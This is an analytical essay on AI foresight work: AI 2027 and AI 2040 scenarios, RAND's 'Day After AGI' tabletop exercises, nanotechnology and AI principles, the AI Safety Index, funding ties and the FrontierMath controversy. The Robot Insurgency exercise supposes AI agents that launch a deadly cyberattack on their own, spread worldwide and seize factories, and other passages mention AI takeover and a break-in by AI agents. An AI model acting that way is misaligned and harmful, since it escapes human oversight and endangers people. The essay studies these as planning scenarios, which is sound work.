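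Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in written steps. He also got many things wrong, as AI 2027 acknowledges.

The AI 2027 scenario gives dates, so people can bet on it. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project announced a $100 bet that AI would reach the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kulveit will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89 percent sure. The team also predicted that just 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027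 poll.

When the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later, partly because shocks could delay it. One reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all delay AI. The AI Futures Project replied that if each shock has a 30 percent chance, none belongs in a story made of likely events. Yet if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms, compares the method to planning a building project one plausible step at a time. People who plan this way usually finish late, because they don't allow for everything that could go wrong.

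Choosing the most likely next step each time also doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of keeping a powerful model secret and a 40 percent chance of releasing it. If it keeps the model secret, two outcomes are equally likely, so each has an overall probability of 30 percent. If it releases the model, one reaction follows 90 percent of the time, so that path has an overall probability of 36 percent. A writer who picks the more likely step each time will have the company keep the model secret and miss the 36 percent path. Writing several drafts probably reduces this problem, but only if the drafts differ in their early steps.

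### AI 2040, a course the authors recommend

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. According to the announcement, *AI 2040*, it describes what the team thinks should happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040.

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how the delay would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI progress quickly under a shared limit, then pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. Those AIs spend years working on how to make a superintelligence safe.

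The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and assumes that each side might hide the rest. It calculates that a secret project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. This calculation gives a rough deadline, and so does the history of arms control. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades.

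AI 2040, written by the same team as AI 2027, recommends an agreement between Washington and Beijing rather than predicting one, so it will not be proved wrong if they never sign. Readers have to judge whether they want the result, whether the plan would work, and whether the governments could be persuaded to adopt it. Engineers can still check parts of the plan, such as Alexander's expectation that the equipment for monitoring data centres would be ready within a year or two.

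Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices but has every other country behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. It therefore gives much more attention to why China might accept a deal than to why an American president would offer one. One reader commented below the AI Futures Project's announcement that a government frightened of AI companies might simply take them over. Anyone using Plan A to guide policy would need to consider that possibility too.

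Writing the plan out as a story exposed a gap in it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recounts that the plan originally called for the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so the revised plan added a crash programme to develop it. The essay recommends that anyone making an ambitious proposal write out what happens next and keep asking whether somebody in the story has an obvious reason to act differently.

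One of the essay's examples is retraining. Workers who lose office jobs to AI could move into manual work, but only until automated researchers solve robotics and machines take those jobs too. Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the middle of AI 2027, OpenBrain doubts that its model Agent-4 is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The prospect of a lawsuit years later would hardly affect what OpenBrain does that week. The essay accepts that the law might still be worthwhile against ordinary misuse, but its supporters would have to describe a future in which the law matters.

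### Existential hope and world-building

The Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute also write about futures they would like to see. The Foresight Institute calls this programme Existential Hope, a term that Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, introduced in 2015 as the counterpart of existential risk. It refers to the chance of an event that makes humanity's prospects much better.

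In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a world-building contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. They wrote a timeline leading to that world and stories about ordinary days in it. Writing about daily life makes an author decide who works, who owns the machines and what people do when they disagree, questions that a phrase like "beneficial AI" leaves open.

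The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* presents two less familiar scenarios. One explores whether narrow AI tools, without autonomous agents, could bring many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. The other is about "d/acc", an approach that favours decentralised, democratic and defensive technology. Its supporters want defences, such as secure software, to advance faster than the means of attack.

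People who write hopeful scenarios argue that the public learns from warnings what to avoid but not what to aim for. If the only detailed scenarios describe races and disasters, people may conclude that nobody has a choice. Alexander makes a similar argument for Plan A, writing that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

The argument is reasonable, but a pleasant future is easier to write if its author assumes away the difficulties. The contest's rules, for example, excluded catastrophe. A critic of the tool scenario could ask, as *Scenario Scrutiny* does, what stops a company from building agents if agents earn more than tools. An author who answers that is starting to propose policy. Without an answer, the scenario can still help people decide what future they want, but it gives them little reason to think they can achieve it.

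### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the characters whose actions a writer working alone would have to guess. The AI Futures Project values this because players pursue the interests of their roles, so they notice moves that a writer might overlook. RAND uses such exercises to find out what officials would need in a crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on events set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse,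 and they advise the president again. In some runs, the players end by working out what the government could have done beforehand.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents launched it on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and taken control of some factories, and they have not explained what they want.

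The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help to shut down networks before it spread. Because the government could hardly do both at once, players wanted a way to trace such an attack quickly, and they looked for steps that would make sense whoever had caused it, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They also found that they didn't know which machines the government could shut down, or how it would get the manufacturers to help.

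Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times in two months. Their table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group had a single official and nine junior analysts. The organisers chose to write a scenario about losing control of AI, so the exercises don't show that this is likely. They are better evidence of gaps in planning. If a player asks for a list of vulnerable power stations and nobody at the table has one, that gap is real whether or not anyone ever loses control of AI.

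Other scenarios in the series pose different problems. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and wants the government's support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities to develop.

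Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so and says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. With that many, RAND could test whether former cabinet officials and junior analysts give different advice in the same crisis, but four runs would be too few to show this.

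### Preparing or predicting

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and pay special attention to those nobody has prepared for. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AGI in the same way and spend less time arguing about when it will arrive. They add that officials often ignore forecasts because a bare probability doesn't tell them whether their actions would change it.

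Kokotajlo and colleagues think they learn more by making a single concrete prediction. They notice questions and connections they had missed when they work out a whole course of events. A concrete prediction also makes them easier to correct, because people who disagree can say so publicly and find out years later who was right. They admit that predicting superhuman AI in 2027 is an "impossible task" but think it is worth trying, for the same reason the American military simulates wars over Taiwan.

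The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since they use the same example. Sarma and colleagues also accept that some trends have predictive value, and the field can't get the resolved forecasts they want until somebody makes dated predictions.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a planner needs to know about probability. Suppose a backup communications network costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage in an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency. It is worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 5 percent. RAND's advice works well if the chance is somewhere between 20 and 40 percent, because the network is worth buying either way. But if it could be 1 percent or 10 percent, the planner needs to know which is more likely, and a set of unranked futures can't help with that. Governments can't afford to prepare for everything, so they need at least rough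 probabilities.

A detailed story can distort those probabilities. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AI 2027 a work of fiction that uses narrative technique where it should use evidence. He refers to an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a woman called Linda as a former student activist. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fits the description, so it makes the less likely statement more convincing.

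Marcus then supposes that the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation proves less than the Linda example because the developments are not independent. Faster AI research, for instance, would make several of the others more likely. If each had a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be 43 percent. Marcus also expected AI agents to remain unreliable demonstrations for years, but METR found in autumn 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which is strong evidence against that prediction. Marcus is right, though, that adding details to a scenario can only lower its probability, and that readers seldom adjust for this.

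The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny* accepts the psychological point. It describes the "simulation heuristic", people's tendency to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and warns that writers may fall for it as well as readers. But it argues that even more confusion goes unnoticed in an abstract argument than in a story, and that outside reviewers can find what the writers glossed over. It also recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and choosing policies that would work in most of them. Kahn's and Wack's successors have always given their clients similar advice.

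An institute can also measure the effect in its own work. Before publishing a scenario, staff can ask a few dozen people to estimate the probability of its main event, such as an AI takeover by 2035, and ask the same question of a similar group who have just read the scenario. If the readers' estimates are much higher, staff can ask them what evidence changed their minds. Readers who can't name any have probably responded to the storytelling.

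## Acting on the findings

An institute that believes it has found a danger or an opportunity usually has to get others to act on it. The Foresight Institute has written rules for developers, awarded prizes and grants, and opened workplaces. The Future of Life Institute has also published principles, but it is now better known for publicly grading AI companies and campaigning for limits on what they build.

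### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute took its model for rules from biology. In July 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. The following February, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict guidelines. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that every experiment's design had to include containment that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued formal rules.

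In February 1999 Drexler, Peterson and at least ten others spent a weekend in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, drafting rules for molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute published them for comment in June 2000. The main ones are about machines that can copy themselves:

- No artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could make it depend on a fuel that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
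- Replicators should not evolve. An ordinary copying error produces a slightly different machine, which might work and be harder to control. If the machine carries its blueprint in a suitably encrypted form, any error scrambles the whole blueprint and the copy fails.
- Replicating systems should leave records that allow investigators to trace them.
- Only developers who accept the rules should have access to the manufacturing technology, though anyone could buy safe products. Insurers could charge these developers less.

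Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led most of the revisions. By version 6, a draft, the rules had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 (Jacobstein, 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*). The institute released that version on the morning one of its associates presented it at a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Nanotech R&D Guidelines new version released*.

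The Guidelines required little more than seven years of intermittent work, but they also had little effect. They were meant for organisations that funded nanotechnology research to adopt, and Jacobstein concedes that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation "made acceptance difficult". Freitas and Merkle, who helped with the drafting, call them only "crudely analogous" to the NIH rules. Biologists in 1975 had experiments they wanted to run, and those with NIH funding had to follow its rules to keep it. Nobody has built a replicator, so no researcher has had to choose between following the Guidelines and finishing an experiment.

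### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how participants and staff arrived at a list of principles. Staff collected proposals from existing reports, surveyed the participants beforehand and revised the list. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing competing versions, and everyone voted. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants.

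When slightly more than a tenth of participants can block a proposal, the statements that pass tend to be general. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), for example, call for AI systems to be safe and for their benefits to reach as many people as possible, but set no deadlines or tests. Even so, not every signatory liked every principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but said this principle "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger.

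The Asilomar AI Principles attracted far more support than the Foresight Guidelines. More than 5,700 people have signed them, including research leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the state senate backed them unanimously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited them while explaining why companies should not be able to escape liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, though it also called them "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

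Research leaders at the leading AI companies signed the principles, one of which asks teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Six years later the Future of Life Institute itself described these companies as being in an "out-of-control race", which the signatures had evidently not been enough to prevent.

### The Feynman Prizes

The Foresight Institute has offered prizes both for finished work and for things nobody had yet managed. According to the institute, its first Feynman Prize, in 1993, went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a tool for removing hydrogen atoms. The second went to Nadrian Seeman, who had made cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Since 1997 the institute has awarded separate prizes for theory and experiment.

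Besides Fraser Stoddart, the only winner who later received a Nobel Prize in chemistry was David Baker, in 2024. He had shared the institute's 2004 theory prize for work on designing proteins. The institute chose well, but both men already ran successful laboratories and would probably have done the same research without its prize. The institute may have gained more than they did, because the prizes brought respected scientists to its conferences when many chemists avoided anything connected with Drexler.

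In 1996 the institute also announced a $250,000 Grand Prize for the first team to build and demonstrate both a working robotic arm and a computing device at the nanoscale. Two entrepreneurs funded the prize, and nobody has claimed it. Such a prize costs the institute little because it pays only for success. But a team would have to spend many times $250,000 to win, and a team that could build such an arm would have better ways to make money. These prizes probably work best when the goal is close and many people can afford to try. In 2025 the institute offered $10,000 for the best new meme about a hopeful, scientifically grounded future, a contest anyone could enter with a few hours of work.

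### Grants and AI hubs

In November 2025 the Foresight Institute announced that it would open two "AI nodes" in early 2026, in San Francisco and Berlin, and that it would give grants unconnected to a node only in exceptional cases. Each node is an office with its own computing cluster and a programme of events. When it launched the scheme, the institute said people could also apply for free desks or computing time without a grant. A partner organisation runs a third node in Cape Town.

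The autumn 2026 round closed on 31 October. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, according to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, and there were three calls:

- "Local compute" is for computers that individuals or communities own and physically control.
- "Coordination and accountability" covers better ways for people and AI systems to cooperate, insurance against AI risks, and independent institutions that assess those risks.
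- "AI-first science" includes automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and biostasis, the preservation of living things in a suspended state.

Staff check the proposals first and send strong ones to technical advisers. They look for projects that could reduce existential risk from AI and reach concrete milestones within one to three years, in case AGI arrives soon. The institute expects applicants to use AI where they might otherwise hire a large team. It also wants speculative projects with a high chance of failure and a large possible benefit, which may be hard to reconcile with such short deadlines. It is also hard to see how a biostasis project would reduce existential risk from AI by 2029.

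The institute supports decentralised computing because it believes a few companies are gaining control of the computers, the talent and the decisions, which could harm both safety and innovation. It hopes for a worldwide network of nodes that share computing power but govern themselves. The grants are far too small to loosen the companies' control directly. A hundred grants of $100,000 would come to $10 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. But the grants could still help a researcher who wants to keep medical records on a local machine, or to study a small model without a company's permission.

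All grantees must make their code, data and results public. This lets others build on the work, but in security research, a program that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. It is too early to judge the nodes, because reviews take about three months and the autumn grants are therefore not due until early 2027. The institute's earlier grants paid for a report on the state of brain emulation, and its past grantees include people at Metaculus and AI Digest.

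### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since 2024, now twice a year. Staff collect public documents, news reports and test results, and send each company a survey. For the summer 2026 edition, they gathered evidence on 37 indicators for each of nine companies. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall results, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the companies that ignored the survey.

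| Company | Grade | Score (A = 4) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02. If the score is a plain average, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one of the seven reviewers graded it a single step higher overall. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral is much too large to be the result of one reviewer's grading.

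The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or lost marks for not answering. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so the Index partly measures openness. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, since customers can then add their own safety controls.

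The institute hopes that embarrassment will counteract the commercial pressure to neglect safety. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and more than half of the companies now answer it, though hardly any were interested at first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though the Future of Life Institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. But two years of grades did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, according to the same edition. The grades may be more useful to legislators, who get a list of specific gaps, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its safety advisers.

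### From the pause letter to the Pro-Human Declaration

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Nearly 32,000 people signed. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote one of the papers the letter cited, objected that it neglected people AI was already harming.

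No leading AI company paused in response to the letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, had predicted that none would, and he started xAI the same year. The letter did get newspapers and politicians to discuss a pause. By 2026 the heads of some AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown, but they had seen three more years of progress by then, so the letter can't explain much of that change. The institute's quieter work in Brussels had a clearer result. It argued that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and the final law does.

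The institute has since turned from AI researchers to voters. In January 2026 it hosted a meeting in New Orleans where trade unionists, religious leaders, conservatives and progressives agreed on 33 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats parts of the Asilomar list and adds to them. Under the Asilomar principles, for example, people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm, and the Declaration adds "as well as who is responsible". It also calls for criminal penalties for some executives and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

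The endorsers range from the American Federation of Teachers to the broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). They could agree partly because they endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles. The Future of Life Institute also launched an advertising campaign in five states that may cost up to $8 million, more than twice the Foresight Institute's total spending in 2024. For its *New Poll* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, and 83 percent agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI. Few people would choose the opposite, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote if control meant higher prices or slower medical progress.

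More than a million people had signed the Declaration by September 2026. Five days after its release, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would let China win the AI race.

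### Build defences, set rules or stop

Some people want to build protective technology first because they assume that somebody will develop the dangerous kind even if the law forbids it. The Foresight Guidelines argue that a ban that is 99.99 percent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignore it. Jacobstein imagined an "immune system" of machines that would detect and disable hostile replicators, but admitted that an attacker might turn it against its owners, much like an autoimmune disease. In AI, the Foresight Institute wants systems that find weaknesses in software, repair them and prove that the repairs work.

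People who set rules for developers expect most developers to behave well if they know what good behaviour is and stand to lose something by ignoring it. Jacobstein considers professional norms at least as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices. Rules also let useful work continue, but if they are too strict, developers may ignore them or move elsewhere.

People who want to stop the most dangerous work doubt that defences or rules will be ready in time, and think some mistakes will be impossible to correct. Bill Joy wanted to give up self-copying nanotechnology altogether, and the writers Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). The Future of Life Institute now takes this position on superintelligence, and points out that societies have already halted human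 cloning.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a few rule-breakers could do. The 99.99 percent argument is strong for replicators, which could be made from carbon and would multiply by themselves. Jacobstein contrasts them with nuclear weapons, where scarce materials have made control partly effective. Advanced AI is closer to the nuclear case for now, because training it takes huge numbers of chips. If a group secretly kept a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed for a forbidden system, and better algorithms halved the requirement every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, the group would have enough after about nine years (13.3 halvings). An imperfectly enforced ban could therefore cause a long delay, which is also the idea behind AI 2040. The delay would be shorter if the group had more chips or AI sped up the research.

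The strategies can also conflict. If thousands of communities owned powerful computers, as the Foresight Institute would like, inspectors would find a ban much harder to enforce. But the strategies can work in sequence. The biologists of 1974 paused experiments, wrote rules and then resumed, and the 2023 letter asked AI companies to do the same. The biologists probably found it easier because their field was small and few of them had a commercial stake in it.

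### Promoting a technology and assessing it

Critics can object that an institute which promotes a technology will not assess it fairly, and the Foresight Guidelines give them some evidence. Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* states the purpose as supporting "active development" while minimising risk. When the Foresight Institute released the Guidelines in 2000, one of its advisers called for vigorous research so that undemocratic governments would not secretly develop the technology first. The Guidelines supported going ahead even though they also state that researchers still had to establish how large and how likely the risks were.

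A similar objection applies to an institute that campaigns against a technology. The Future of Life Institute grades companies while asking governments to forbid what several of them are trying to build. Axios notes that the institute's reviewers include prominent people who share its worries. Those reviewers may be right, but a panel with more varied views would make the low grades harder to dismiss.

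The usual reply is that developers and officials listen only to people who take part. Biologists obeyed the 1974 moratorium because other biologists had asked them to. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that the Foresight Institute has sat on an American advisory group for international nanotechnology standards since 2005. An institute that wanted to abolish the field would have had little to contribute there. Enthusiasts also study dangers that nobody else has thought of, as Drexler did when he described gray goo.

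The reply is too strong. Taking part gives an institute knowledge and contacts, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. Most chemists ignored the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology for decades. Congress listened to the Office of Technology Assessment and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, although neither promoted a technology.

An institute that wants to do both can state in advance what finding would lead it to advise against the technology, and invite an opponent to check its work. The Foresight Institute did part of this in May 2000, when it invited Joy to a discussion of the draft Guidelines. Jacobstein added Joy's suggestion that developers be required to carry insurance, but the Guidelines still recommended going ahead with the technology.

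## Staying independent of funders and AI companies

An institute that takes no side for or against AI can still depend on people who do. One or two donors may supply most of its money, and some of its donors or staff may own shares in AI companies. It may need data that only those companies have, and the companies may hire its best researchers. These ties can affect its research even if nobody falsifies a result, because staff can pick questions whose answers will upset no one.

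### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for much of the nonprofit research on AI safety. Most of its grant money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists gifts from the foundation of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped OpenAI analyse a break-in by AI agents in July.

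A donor this large can influence an institute without giving instructions. If next year's salaries depend on one foundation, a director may drop a project that would annoy the foundation's staff, and nobody outside will hear of it. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving conceded in 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

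The terms of a gift make some difference to the recipient's independence. Epoch AI can spend the $22.7 million on whatever its staff think most useful, because the foundation gave it for general support. An earlier $2.74 million was for a public tracker of data centres, so the donor had a say in the subject. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. This is probably true, and they would find it hard to offend their main donor because they depend on its money.

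### Donors and staff with shares in AI companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion, using the company's valuation in February 2026, nine months before its shares were due to start trading. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, so some of their money will probably go to nonprofits that work on AI safety, including those that evaluate Anthropic.

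Anthropic's safety policy, revised that February, requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But a reviewer who owns no shares can still depend on gifts from people who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

Institutes differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

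An institute that refuses tainted gifts protects itself but not the field. If rich employees of AI companies prefer to fund groups whose work makes their company look responsible, those groups will grow and groups that want to stop AI development will not. The balance of published work would then shift even if every researcher were honest. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it for Anthropic's sake, though a foundation can also turn down a campaign because it disagrees with the aim.

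The Future of Life Institute has a less obvious connection to an AI company through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic gets the highest grade in the institute's AI Safety Index. Outside experts set the grades, and the institute's leaders have publicly attacked Anthropic, so there is little sign that Tallinn's investment has won the company favourable treatment, but readers of the Index should still know about it.

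### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and the problems were new and unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors.

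On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. The contractor believed most people had assumed that only Epoch AI would see the questions and answers.

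OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, owned them and had access to most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" the institute from disclosing who was paying and what they could see. But Epoch AI later admitted that the contract never stopped staff from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that they needed permission only to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Staff had told some mathematicians about the company funding but not others.

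Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Readers urged him to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If its engineers have the answers and twenty ideas for improving a model, they could build a small model to test each idea, keep the best one, and repeat the process the next week. A rival that has to send each finished model to Epoch AI for grading gets only one score for it and learns much less. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities when they were giving one company a better way to develop them. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath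 to guide the development of o3.

Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm its 25 percent figure. Besiroglu's apology mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said staff were still developing that set. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Glazer says he believes OpenAI's figure but cannot vouch for it. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reports that Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

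Epoch AI then planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of the problems, which would provide a useful but rough check. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would score between about 19 and 31 percent on a set of 50 only about two times in three. Epoch AI could therefore use the set to detect a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not one that had gained only a few points that way. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. This score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Epoch AI used a newer set of problems and OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing time.

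Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to announce both publicly. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned another set of even harder problems. Continuing the work is defensible if the new terms are public, since good tests are expensive and few others were offering to pay for this one. The secrecy did more damage than the money, and it came partly from a contract that the institute could have refused.

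### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Three months after his apology, Besiroglu left to lead a new company, Mechanize, which aims for the "full automation of all work", as Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. The company makes simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test their models. The launch embarrassed Epoch AI. *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) quotes a post by one of Epoch AI's directors: "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis."

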